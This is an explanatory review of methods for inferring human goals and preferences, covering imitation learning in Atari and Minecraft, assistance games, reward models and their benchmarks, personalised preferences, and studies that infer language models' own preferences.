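The pauses deal with human reaction time, a problem that programmed demonstrators don't have. People take about a quarter of a second to react, so an ordinary recording pairs each action with a later frame than the one that prompted it. In one example from the game Breakout, the ball was falling to the left of the player's paddle. The player pressed "left" 287 milliseconds (17 frames) later and missed the ball. In the recording, the player appears to ignore the ball and then move left for no reason. Reaction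 time therefore causes the misspecification problem again, because a program that assumes people do what they want at each moment may infer that the player doesn't mind losing the ball.

With more time to think, the players played too well to suit the forum proposal. They were amateurs who already knew the games, and in eight games their scores were comparable to the listed world records or better. Zhang and colleagues call the players' decisions near-optimal, so copying the players is a sensible strategy.

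Beating such players is hard even for a program that knows their goal. One of the best reinforcement learning agents of 2018, which had trained on the games' actual scores, scored below the players' average for 15-minute sessions in 11 of the 19 games with figures for both. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, the agent scored 384 and the players averaged 38,715. The versions of the games may have differed slightly, and later agents play much better. But a benchmark that used these recordings would have to show separately that its learners could beat the players when given the score. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a learner that fell short had misunderstood the goal or lacked skill.

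CrowdPlay is closer to what the proposer wanted, because its players, recruited online, vary widely in skill. The same is true of the older Atari Grand Challenge collection. Designers could select the lowest-scoring games from either, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the player was a beginner trying to win. Some low scores will come from good players who had bad luck, or from people who had lost interest.

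### How far copying gets

Beating human players would be a modest step if a network trained to imitate them already played as well as they do. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) measured how well such networks play. They trained networks to predict which buttons a player pressed from the screen image in five Atari games, two scenarios from the shooting game Doom and six games published after 2010. The Atari recordings came from Atari-HEAD and the Atari Grand Challenge. For each newer game, two people each supplied half an hour of play.

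The table gives their best average scores for a selection of games. The last column is scaled so that random play is 0% and the human players are 100%. In the Atari games, the human figure is the average of the top 5% of games in the Atari Grand Challenge, so the copies are compared with strong play.

| Game | Random play | Human players | Behavioural cloning | Cloning, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
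| Q\*bert | 162.9 | 23,464.0 | 9,691.6 | 41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 4,740.2 | 1,812.1 | 38 |
| Doom, collecting health packs | 3.1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 35 |
| Space Invaders | 158.8 | 1,775.9 | 564.9 | 25 |
| BeamNG.drive | 27.8 | 3,525 | 477.1 | 13 |
| Doom, fighting | 2.5 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173.3 | 12,902.5 | 811.7 | 5 |
| Super Hexagon | 3.3 | 112.5 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Video Pinball | 22,622.4 | 34,880.1 | 21,715.0 | −7 |

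The networks learned something despite their low scores. In BeamNG.drive, a driving game, the network accelerated and steered the right way but kept hitting walls. In Crypt of the NecroDancer, it hit nearby enemies and moved along the tunnels, but often threw away its weapon or blew itself up. The networks also kept getting better at predicting which buttons the players pressed long after their scores had stopped rising.

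The choice of demonstrator made a large difference. In Q\*bert, training on all the recordings gave a result barely above random play, while training on only the best 5% raised it to more than 20% of the human level. In Space Invaders, training on two good games worked about as well as training on all 905, with scores of 193 and 190. These results support the proposer's assumption that copying beginners would go badly. They also show that picking out the best games for a learner would be cheating, because it uses the hidden score.

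One result from Doom suggests that a player's style, as well as their skill, affects how easy they are to copy. Three people with the same goal each got the highest possible score in every recorded game of the health-pack scenario, but the networks that copied them individually averaged from 4 to 11 points, depending on the player.

A network trained to imitate players can predict their button presses accurately and still learn the wrong reason for them. When a Doom player fires the plasma gun, a blue flash lingers on the screen. Most frames in which the player is holding the fire button therefore contain the flash, and a network may learn to fire when it sees blue. Partly to limit such false clues, Kanervisto and colleagues gave their networks no earlier frames or actions, which left them without memory. They also tried pairing each action with an earlier frame to allow for players' reaction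 times. In three of the Atari games, a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds, improved the scores substantially. The shift is a crude correction for slow reactions and gives the network no information about what players want.

### Learning from ranked games

Early attempts to infer a reward function from Atari play did poorly, even when the demonstrators were expert programs. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to Atari by first compressing each screen into a short list of numbers. Their method did better than the unmodified algorithm but stayed well below expert level in the games they tried.

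Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, got past the demonstrator by giving the learner a little more information. Their algorithm, T-REX, is the one that Niekum described to Quanta Magazine, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. It fits a network that assigns a reward r(s) to each situation s, so that higher-ranked recordings get higher totals. If recording j ranks above recording i, the network's probability for that ranking is

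P(j above i) = exp(Σⱼ r(s)) / [exp(Σᵢ r(s)) + exp(Σⱼ r(s))]

where Σᵢ and Σⱼ add up the rewards over all the situations in each recording. This is the Boltzmann formula with whole recordings in place of options. If the network gives j a total of 3 and i a total of 1, it assigns about 88% to the correct ranking, and training pushes the totals further apart. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

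Suppose someone ranks three recordings of the cleaning robot's owner cleaning, in which the owner collected 10, 20 and 30 grams of dust. A reward that rises with the amount of dust collected explains the ranking. That reward keeps rising past 30 grams, so a robot that maximises it may collect 48. The owner doesn't have to clean well, or even consistently, because T-REX replaces the assumption that people mostly choose good actions with the much weaker one that someone can tell which attempts turned out better.

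The ranked recordings still have to differ in the right ways. If the owner also ran the vacuum cleaner for 5, 10 and 15 minutes in the three recordings, a reward for running time explains the ranking equally well, and the robot may leave its motor on all day. If the owner missed the same corner every time, the robot can't learn from the ranking that clean corners matter. Extrapolation makes both faults worse, because the trained policy goes far beyond anything in the recordings.

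T-REX surpassed its best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games in the main experiment, often more than doubling its score. But most of the demonstrators were copies of a reinforcement learning agent, which Brown, Goo and colleagues saved at different stages of training to get demonstrations of varying quality. A half-trained agent makes mistakes that diminish with practice, while people can also keep using a bad strategy for years. Success with such agents is therefore encouraging but doesn't show how well the method would work with human demonstrators.

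The ranking also breaks the rules of the forum proposal if it comes from the game's score. A person could rank the games by watching them, but this would give the learner information about the goal. Brown, Goo and colleagues report that T-REX tolerates errors in the ranking and can learn by watching a demonstrator gradually improve. The designers of a benchmark could therefore avoid both problems by sorting each beginner's games by date and assuming that later ones are generally better. That assumption seems reasonable for someone's first few hours with a game, but less so for their tenth, when they may be bored or experimenting.

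### Adding eye movements

The forum reply cited two studies as analyses of inverse reinforcement learning on Atari-HEAD, but neither involves inferring a reward. One is Kanervisto and colleagues' test of behavioural cloning. The other is *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), in which Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues trained agents in the usual way, on the games' own scores. They wanted to show which parts of the screen influenced an agent's decisions, and used the human players' eye movements to check whether people looked at the same places.

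Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, did infer rewards from these players' games, using T-REX. They assumed that where a player looks is evidence of what the player is trying to do, so they added a penalty to T-REX's training that grows when the network ignores parts of the screen that players look at. There is no penalty for using other parts as well, because people can keep track of things without looking at them. The learner needs the eye movements only in training.

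Averaged over 20 games, the penalty improved T-REX's performance by 390%. Behavioural cloning improved by 95%, and a variant of cloning that is given only the screen and must infer the player's actions improved by 343%. These are large gains from data that leave the demonstrations unchanged. In Breakout, for example, players always notice the ball, but a network can easily miss it because it is only a few pixels in size.

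All three percentages compare a method with the same method without eye movements, not with the players. If T-REX had scored 100 points in a game in which people scored 3,000, a 390% improvement would raise its score to 490. A few games with original scores close to zero can also inflate an average of percentages. The study therefore shows that gaze helps a learner, but these averages don't establish that the learner matched or surpassed the people it watched, which the forum proposal requires.

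Gaze could narrow the explanations that fit someone's actions, since a player who steers left while watching a bonus probably wants the bonus. But people also look at threats. A player who stares at a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man may be about to eat it or flee from it, and the learner still has to infer which from what happens next.

### Minecraft tasks without a score

Atari games leave little doubt about what a player might want. In Pong, almost the only sensible thing to do is return the ball. Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players dig, build and keep animals in a world made of blocks, so a learner can't guess the task from the game alone.

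Rohin Shah and others used this freedom for BASALT, a competition they launched in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It has four tasks:

- find a cave and stop once inside it;
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it, without harming the village;
- build a house in the style of a village, again without damage, and give a tour of it.

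The organisers supplied a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Writing one for the waterfall would mean defining "beautiful" in terms of blocks and pixels. Even for the cave, a program that checked for darkness and stone overhead would accept a hole the agent had dug itself.

People therefore do the scoring. A judge watches two recordings of the same task and decides which player did better. The organisers turn these decisions into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. It describes each competitor by an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. The probability that A beats B is

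Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a difference into a probability, as in a bell curve, and β here measures how much a competitor's performance varies from one attempt to the next. With the usual β of about 4.17, an agent rated 30 should beat one rated 25 in about 79% of comparisons if both uncertainties are 1. An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one, and each further comparison usually reduces the uncertainty. To get an overall ranking, the organisers put the ratings for the four tasks on a common scale and average them.

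Judges who compare agents in pairs don't have to decide how many points a waterfall deserves, but the resulting ratings are relative. An agent can come first in the cave task without ever finding a cave if the others do worse, and ratings from different years are hard to compare unless some of the same competitors take part in both. Judges also see only the recording, so an agent may not be marked down for trapping a villager behind a wall while the camera points elsewhere.

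KAIROS, the winning team in 2021, divided each task into stages. It trained one network to recognise what was on the screen, such as a cave entrance or an animal, and another to move around by imitating people. The team hand-coded the sequence of actions for much of the building. Human players still did considerably better. The win shows more about what programmers can add to a learning system than about whether a program can learn the goal from recordings.

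In 2022, entrants could start from much stronger imitators, OpenAI's VPT models. OpenAI had first used a smaller set of recordings to train a program that guesses which keys the player in a video is pressing, and then trained the VPT models on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. UniTeam, one of the leading teams, used a VPT model to find the recorded situation most similar to the current one, and copied what the person had done next until the two situations were no longer similar. The top team, GoUp, combined learned components with hand-written rules. Human players were again far ahead of every entry.

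These contests don't show whether the agents misunderstood the tasks or lacked the skill to do them. A program can have an accurate model of a village house and still be unable to place a door. KAIROS avoided part of the skill problem by scripting the skill, and others by copying it, but neither approach requires the program to represent what the person wants. The results are from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

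To make later tests cheaper, the organisers released a dataset called BEDD in 2023. It contains 26 million pairs of screen images and actions from nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, and more than 3,000 comparisons in which judges assessed people and programs. A research team can train on the same demonstrations as everyone else, and have judges compare its agent with recordings of earlier competitors instead of waiting for the next contest. But the team still needs judges, because past verdicts don't cover a new agent's behaviour. If the team trains a reward model to imitate the judges, it must also check that model's accuracy.

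### Helping a player whose goal is hidden

The forum proposal also has a harder version, in which the learner has to help someone else. Experimenters record people playing a game alongside a second player, who may be a person or a program and may be friendly, indifferent or hostile. The two players see the game from different positions and have different controls. The experimenters then train a very good imitator of the first player and distribute it with the benchmark.

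The learner takes the second player's place. It gets none of the recordings and never sees the first player's reward. It plays with the imitator, observes the imitator's actions, and is scored on how much reward the imitated person would have received. Optionally, the learner also gets a rough detector that indicates which part of the scene the other player controls.

Copying doesn't help much here. If the first player carries bricks and the learner can only open doors, the learner has to work out where the bricks are going and open the right door. The proposer had never seen a paper that did this, and thought good scores would justify much more optimism about solving alignment.

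The imitator makes the test cheap and repeatable, but it may also be the weakest part of the design. Like any cloned policy, it is most reliable in situations that resemble the recordings, and a very helpful learner can create situations unlike them. For example, if the learner opens a door that nobody opened in the recordings, the imitator may walk into a wall when a person would have gone through the door. The benchmark could then give a lower score to the more useful learner. Experimenters could check for this by having some of the learners play with real people.

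The harder version is close to an assistance game, the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In their notation, the person and the robot act at the same time in situation s, and the reward they share is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the person. Since both want the same total, the person has a reason to act informatively and the robot has a reason to pay attention.

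Suppose a player is building either a tower or a wall, and the assistant initially considers the two equally likely. Someone building a tower places the next block on top of the last one 80% of the time, and someone building a wall 30% of the time. When the player places a block on top, the probability of a tower rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

A correct block from the assistant saves the player one action, and a wrong one wastes two, because the player has to clear it away and redo some work. Before the first observation, placing a block for a tower is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 actions, so the assistant should wait. After the observation, it is worth 0.73 − 0.27 × 2, or about 0.18. If the player places a second block on top, the probability rises to 88% and the value to 0.63. The assistant's caution follows from its uncertainty and the number of actions a mistake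 wastes, so it doesn't need a separate rule about when to be cautious.

It does need roughly correct figures for how people build. If tower builders start with a wide base and the figures don't reflect this, the assistant will mistake the base for a wall and help with the wrong thing. Calculating the best action also becomes very difficult when there are many possible goals and steps, because the assistant has to consider what it might learn from each action as well as what the action achieves.

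Overcooked-AI, which Micah Carroll and others introduced in 2019, tests how well a program coordinates with a partner. Two cooks share a cramped simulated kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both get points for each soup, so the program doesn't have to infer the goal. Programs that had trained only with copies of themselves worked very well together but did much worse with people. They played as if their partner would make the same efficient moves as they did, and got in the way when the partner didn't. Training with a model of human play, built by behavioural cloning, gave better results with real people. A program can therefore have exactly the same goal as a person and still be a poor helper if it wrongly predicts what the person will do.

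Cassidy Laidlaw and others brought the two parts together in 2025, with a Minecraft task in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no program could list them all with a probability for each, as was done in the tower example. Their method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which results the person would value. It combines these predictions with a search through possible sequences of moves, an approach taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero. The assistant can then place blocks where it is fairly sure the plan has them and leave alone the parts of the house it can't yet predict.

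In simulation, AssistanceZero outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning methods that don't plan this way. When people then built houses with the assistant's help, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish. This covers much of the forum's harder version, with real people in the final test instead of an imitator.

The number of actions an assistant saves a participant is a measure of its usefulness, but it can save many without knowing the participant's whole plan. Most houses have four walls and a roof, so finishing a half-built wall is a safe guess. The designers also narrowed the problem by training the assistant on people who want to build houses. If a participant wanted to clear the site and leave it flat, the assistant might well mistake the first few missing blocks for the start of a cellar.

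## What language models infer about people's preferences

An assistant that has only observed people building houses has little basis for predicting that someone will build a cellar. A language model learns from a much wider record of what people do and want, because developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing.

### Pretraining as imitation

In this first stage, called pretraining, the program reads part of a text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). If the words are w₁, w₂ and so on, training adjusts the network to make

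−Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

as small as possible. This is behavioural cloning on a vast scale. The text so far is the situation, the next word is the action, and everyone whose writing is in the training data is a demonstrator.

Language models trained to imitate human text share a known weakness of behavioural cloning. In use, the model continues its own text instead of other people's, so an early mistake can lead it to write things that no human author would have written.

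Text can teach a model a great deal about what people want, because people write about it constantly. A model that predicts text well has to give "furious" a higher probability than "delighted" after "She came home to find her vase in pieces, and she was …", and it can learn to do so without anyone listing vases as a feature. People also write down explanations of each other's behaviour, such as that someone walked to a closed café because they had the opening hours wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that such explanations rest on shared assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. Many of those assumptions are written down in the text a model is trained on. Their theorem still holds, since treating what people write about motives as roughly true is itself an assumption, but it seems a fairly safe one.

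However, pretraining does not make the model use this knowledge to benefit anyone. Suppose someone types "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" On the internet, the next lines might be an answer, a joke, another question or an advertisement, and a perfect imitator would produce each as often as it occurs there. The model also could not have learned the wishes of a single demonstrator, because the text comes from millions of people with incompatible values, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They suggest that training on this text gives a model the perspectives of a population rather than those of a single coherent agent. A pretrained model may therefore represent what many kinds of people want without identifying which kind is asking.

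### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers can make the model more helpful by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the replies to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

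P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper. It is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, the same rule that applied to the commuter's two routes.

Suppose answer a to the carpet question recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it with cold water, and answer b begins with a history of carpets. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person will choose a is σ(0.8), or about 69%. The training loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the person chooses a, and −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if they choose b, because the model gave b a lower probability.

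When a person chooses a over b, training raises r(a) and lowers r(b), each in proportion to the 31% probability the model had given to the choice of b. With a step size of 1, much larger than anyone would use, the scores become 1.51 and 0.09, and the predicted probability of choosing a rises to 81%. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so it also changes the scores of similar answers to other questions. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the predicted probability, which depends only on their difference. The comparisons therefore give no direct reason to think that people like an essay with a score of 3 more than a recipe with a score of 2.

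Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores become the reward for training the language model, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, which people found much more useful than the text predictor it started from. The human feedback in RLHF may be indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open language model whose final training stage used 75,815 prompts from a public dataset. The dataset records which answers people had preferred, but this stage ignored those records and took every reward from an off-the-shelf reward model.

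The person in the example chose between two descriptions of how to clean a carpet without trying either. If answer b had sounded more expert while confidently recommending a product that ruins wool, many people would have chosen it, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly. This is the same misspecification problem that arises when learning from recorded behaviour, but here the data are comparisons.

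### What reward-model benchmarks test

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a point each time it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would get 50%. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the better answer to some of the harder chat prompts is the less flattering one. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models overlook small errors in content or favour an answer because it looks more polished, two faults that RewardBench rarely exposes.

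Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than the original RewardBench by offering four answers, usually with only one correct, so that guessing gets 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real users' queries that had not been published before. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original. The table shows results for the best reward model Malik and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 84.1.

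| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Prompts | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | an answer without invented facts | 475 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | an answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 66.3 |
| Maths | the correct solution | 183 | 77.6 |
| Safety | proper compliance or refusal | 450 | 96.7 |
| Focus | an answer to the question actually asked | 495 | 98.4 |
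| Ties | that all correct answers beat all wrong ones, without strong favourites among them | 102 | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would push a language model towards always saying red, although green is equally correct. The scores date from 2025, and newer reward models may well do better.

RewardBench 2 predicts results well in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks one of several answers to a prompt. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, including maths, coding and general knowledge. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The 2024 paper on RM-Bench had found a similar link for code and maths.

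Benchmark scores predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, using the PPO algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A related method that trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model, had raised the average to 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised it to about the same level as the related method. But results fell sharply when a reward model came from a different family of language models than the one in training, or had learned from different kinds of prompt, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found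 that top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling is nearly the same task as the benchmark, since in both the reward model picks from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes in response to the scores and starts to produce answers of a kind the reward model has never scored.

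Most of this tests whether a reward model can recognise a good answer, rather than whether it can find out what someone wants. A maths solution, for example, is correct whoever asked for it. Where users might disagree about what a model should do, as in parts of the safety domain, Malik and colleagues deliberately kept to conservative cases. This makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out many cases where preferences differ. Newer benchmarks have mostly extended the approach to other kinds of output. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers answers that mix text with images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports.

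Some tests do use people's own judgments. The 2024 study introduced PPE, part of which measures agreement with human preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says that only this part of PPE captures users' subjective preferences, among the benchmarks it uses. But a reward model scores well on this part by predicting the votes of whoever voted, so the test measures knowledge of what is popular.

Ordinary capability tests are a poor substitute for measuring helpfulness. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of language models with more than 70 billion parameters, one by standard benchmarks and one by helpfulness, which was scored by a reward model rather than by people. The rank correlation was only 0.15, but giving more weight to the most informative questions raised it to 0.71. With another reward model,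 the same change raised the correlation from 0.04 to just 0.33, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of reward model.

### Inferring one person's preferences

A benchmark that tests whether a model can infer an unstated preference needs a person with unusual wishes and some evidence of what those wishes are. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides both, although its best-known result does not use the evidence.

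The material comes from LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question has a list of about five things that the person who asked it wanted the answer to cover. The designers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write pairs of answers, one covering the listed points and the other deliberately avoiding them. For example, if someone asks which opera to see first and wants to hear about cheap tickets and short running times, the second answer might be an excellent introduction to Wagner that mentions neither. There are 2,830 pairs, each from a different user.

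Human raters scored every answer from 1 to 5. On the user's own criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both scored well on general quality, but Ma and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that only personal preference separates them. For questions about society, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a judge could gain some points just by picking the generally better answer.

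Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the table above, scored between 67% and 72%. In this main test, however, the judges received only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so they could not infer, for example, that the user wanted short operas. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance scores to an overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. The 75.94% therefore measures how well a model can predict a person's preferences from knowledge of the average person, and is no evidence of how well it can learn from that person's past.

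In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested this by adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt, up to ten of them, with the background the user had given for each. Adding this raw history lowered accuracy. They then trained a second model, a "planner", to read the history and list what the user would probably want from the new answer. When this list replaced the raw history, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the judges were given the true list of criteria.

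The judges could apply a person's criteria when given them, but they were bad at inferring those criteria from the person's history. The failure with raw histories may be partly due to unfamiliar input, since most reward models learn from prompts and answers alone. Better training might fix that without any deeper understanding of people.

A user's past questions are also fairly weak evidence of their preferences, because they show what the user was curious about but not which answers they liked. Edits would often reveal more. If a user always deletes the greeting from emails that a model drafts, the model can infer that they may prefer emails without one, which their earlier questions would not have shown. As with any behaviour, there are other explanations. For example, the user may know these particular recipients well.

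Ma and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how language models behave after training. They compared the ranking of six reward models on the benchmark with the quality of the personalised answers that resulted from using each one. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. They call the benchmark "a faithful predictor", and it did beat an earlier personalised benchmark, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation below about 0.83 could plausibly be due to chance. Ma and colleagues reply that each model's accuracy is precise because it rests on hundreds of pairs. This makes the benchmark's ranking of the six models more reliable, but it doesn't show that the ranking would predict results for another model.

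### Whose preferences to learn

Reward models fail individuals partly because they merge everyone's comparisons into one set of scores. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist. In her example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so training favours directness for everyone.

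With these figures, the fitted difference between the two answers is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. A hundred people who all mildly prefer directness, and choose it 60% of the time, would produce the same difference. A direct answer is right for everyone in this second group but wrong for 40 people in the first. If each person makes only one comparison, developers can't tell the two groups apart from the data. If each person makes five, and developers record who made each one, the groups are easy to tell apart, because people with firm tastes choose the same way every time, while only about 9% of those with a mild preference would do so by chance.

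An aggregated reward model gives two options the same score when people are evenly split between them and when nobody cares either way, so its scores don't distinguish these cases. Gârbacea makes the stronger claim that such a model can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, which isn't quite right because unanimity produces a large difference in score.

Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because reward models use numerical scores, but she takes from it the broader point that every way of combining preferences favours some people over others. The data make this worse, because the people who compare answers are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. She cites work which found that models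 predict minorities' judgements less accurately, even when they predict the majority's well.

She cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that gives models a user's history, as evidence that personalisation works. She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with unusual tastes gain and nobody loses, but this holds only if the system infers those tastes correctly. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, adding raw histories made judgements worse, and a user with ordinary tastes would have been better off with the average.

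The mathematics doesn't settle what a difference between individuals means. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method separates a shared goal from each demonstrator's bias, and the robot pursues only the goal. One of the techniques Gârbacea describes also splits the reward into a universal part and a personal part, but the system is supposed to serve both. The same comparisons fit either reading, so if a user consistently chooses answers that flatter them, someone has to decide whether that is a weakness to correct for or a taste to respect.

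Gârbacea acknowledges the dangers of filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which individual differences count only within safety limits that apply to everyone. This seems sensible for tone and length, which hardly affect anyone but the user. Setting the limits still requires aggregating preferences, because people disagree about them too, and on her own argument there is no neutral way to do it. The dispute is therefore mainly about which matters each user may decide and which must be the same for everyone.

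### Inferring what a model prefers

Researchers have recently used these methods to infer language models' own preferences from their choices. They ask a model many times which of two outcomes it would choose, then fit a score to each outcome, much as a reward model scores answers. In 2025, Mazeika and others found that the choices often fit a coherent ranking, which sometimes included preferences that developers had not intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Such rankings matter for safety if they guide what a model does.

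A single set of scores doesn't always explain a model's choices. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models with four sets of 50 items, including jokes and the people in the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one person or another. If choices came from a single ranking plus random noise, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than random noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete.

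Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with the model following one at a time. They compare the model to a parliament whose members each have coherent views but whose votes can form cycles. Describing the Moral Machine choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B took nearly five rankings, compared with only one for Gemma 4 31B and between two and three for human participants. However, describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people also took nearly five. City populations are a matter of fact, so a mixture can also come from patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues' tests also show that the method becomes less reliable at around five rankings.

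Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models will work harder for what they choose. They first fitted a ranking for each of seven models in four areas: three concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned policy proposals. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so a single ranking was a good summary on this material.

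The models then wrote competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which could not see the promise, judged each of 8,400 pairs of entries. If the preferences worked as incentives, entries written for a preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

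Zhou and Ackerman checked that better work was possible and that the judges could detect it. The table shows the results of all four comparisons, excluding ties.

| What differed between the prompts | Entry expected to differ | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | high-ranked | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to do well | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
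| Harmful cause or no cause at all | harmful cause | 40.5% |

The appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could still increase their effort, or something like it. The last row shows that a bad enough promised consequence can affect quality. The experiment can't rule out a very small effect of preferences, and a model may treat an imaginary sponsor as part of the exercise. The experiment also doesn't show that the rankings never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but results for task performance were mixed or null. So a ranking might influence what a model recommends without affecting how well it writes.

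Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour in games where a player's interests conflict with those of others. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, first answered questions about dividing money and helping the environment. The questions came from fifteen decision tasks, most of them established in experimental economics. The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy was described in the prompt. In one game, players contribute to a common fund. In another, they risk a shared loss if they contribute too little, and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out.

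The same formula describes what a player values in both settings:

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

where X is the player's money, Y the partner's and E the result for the environment. The weight θ_m measures how much money matters, θ_a how much of that concern goes to the partner, θ_eq the dislike of unequal payoffs, and θ_env concern for the environment. (The original divides everything by ten, which only rescales it.) To turn values into actions, Abels and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule and allow for impatience, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and random slips. They estimate these together with the weights, so a low contribution doesn't automatically count as selfishness.

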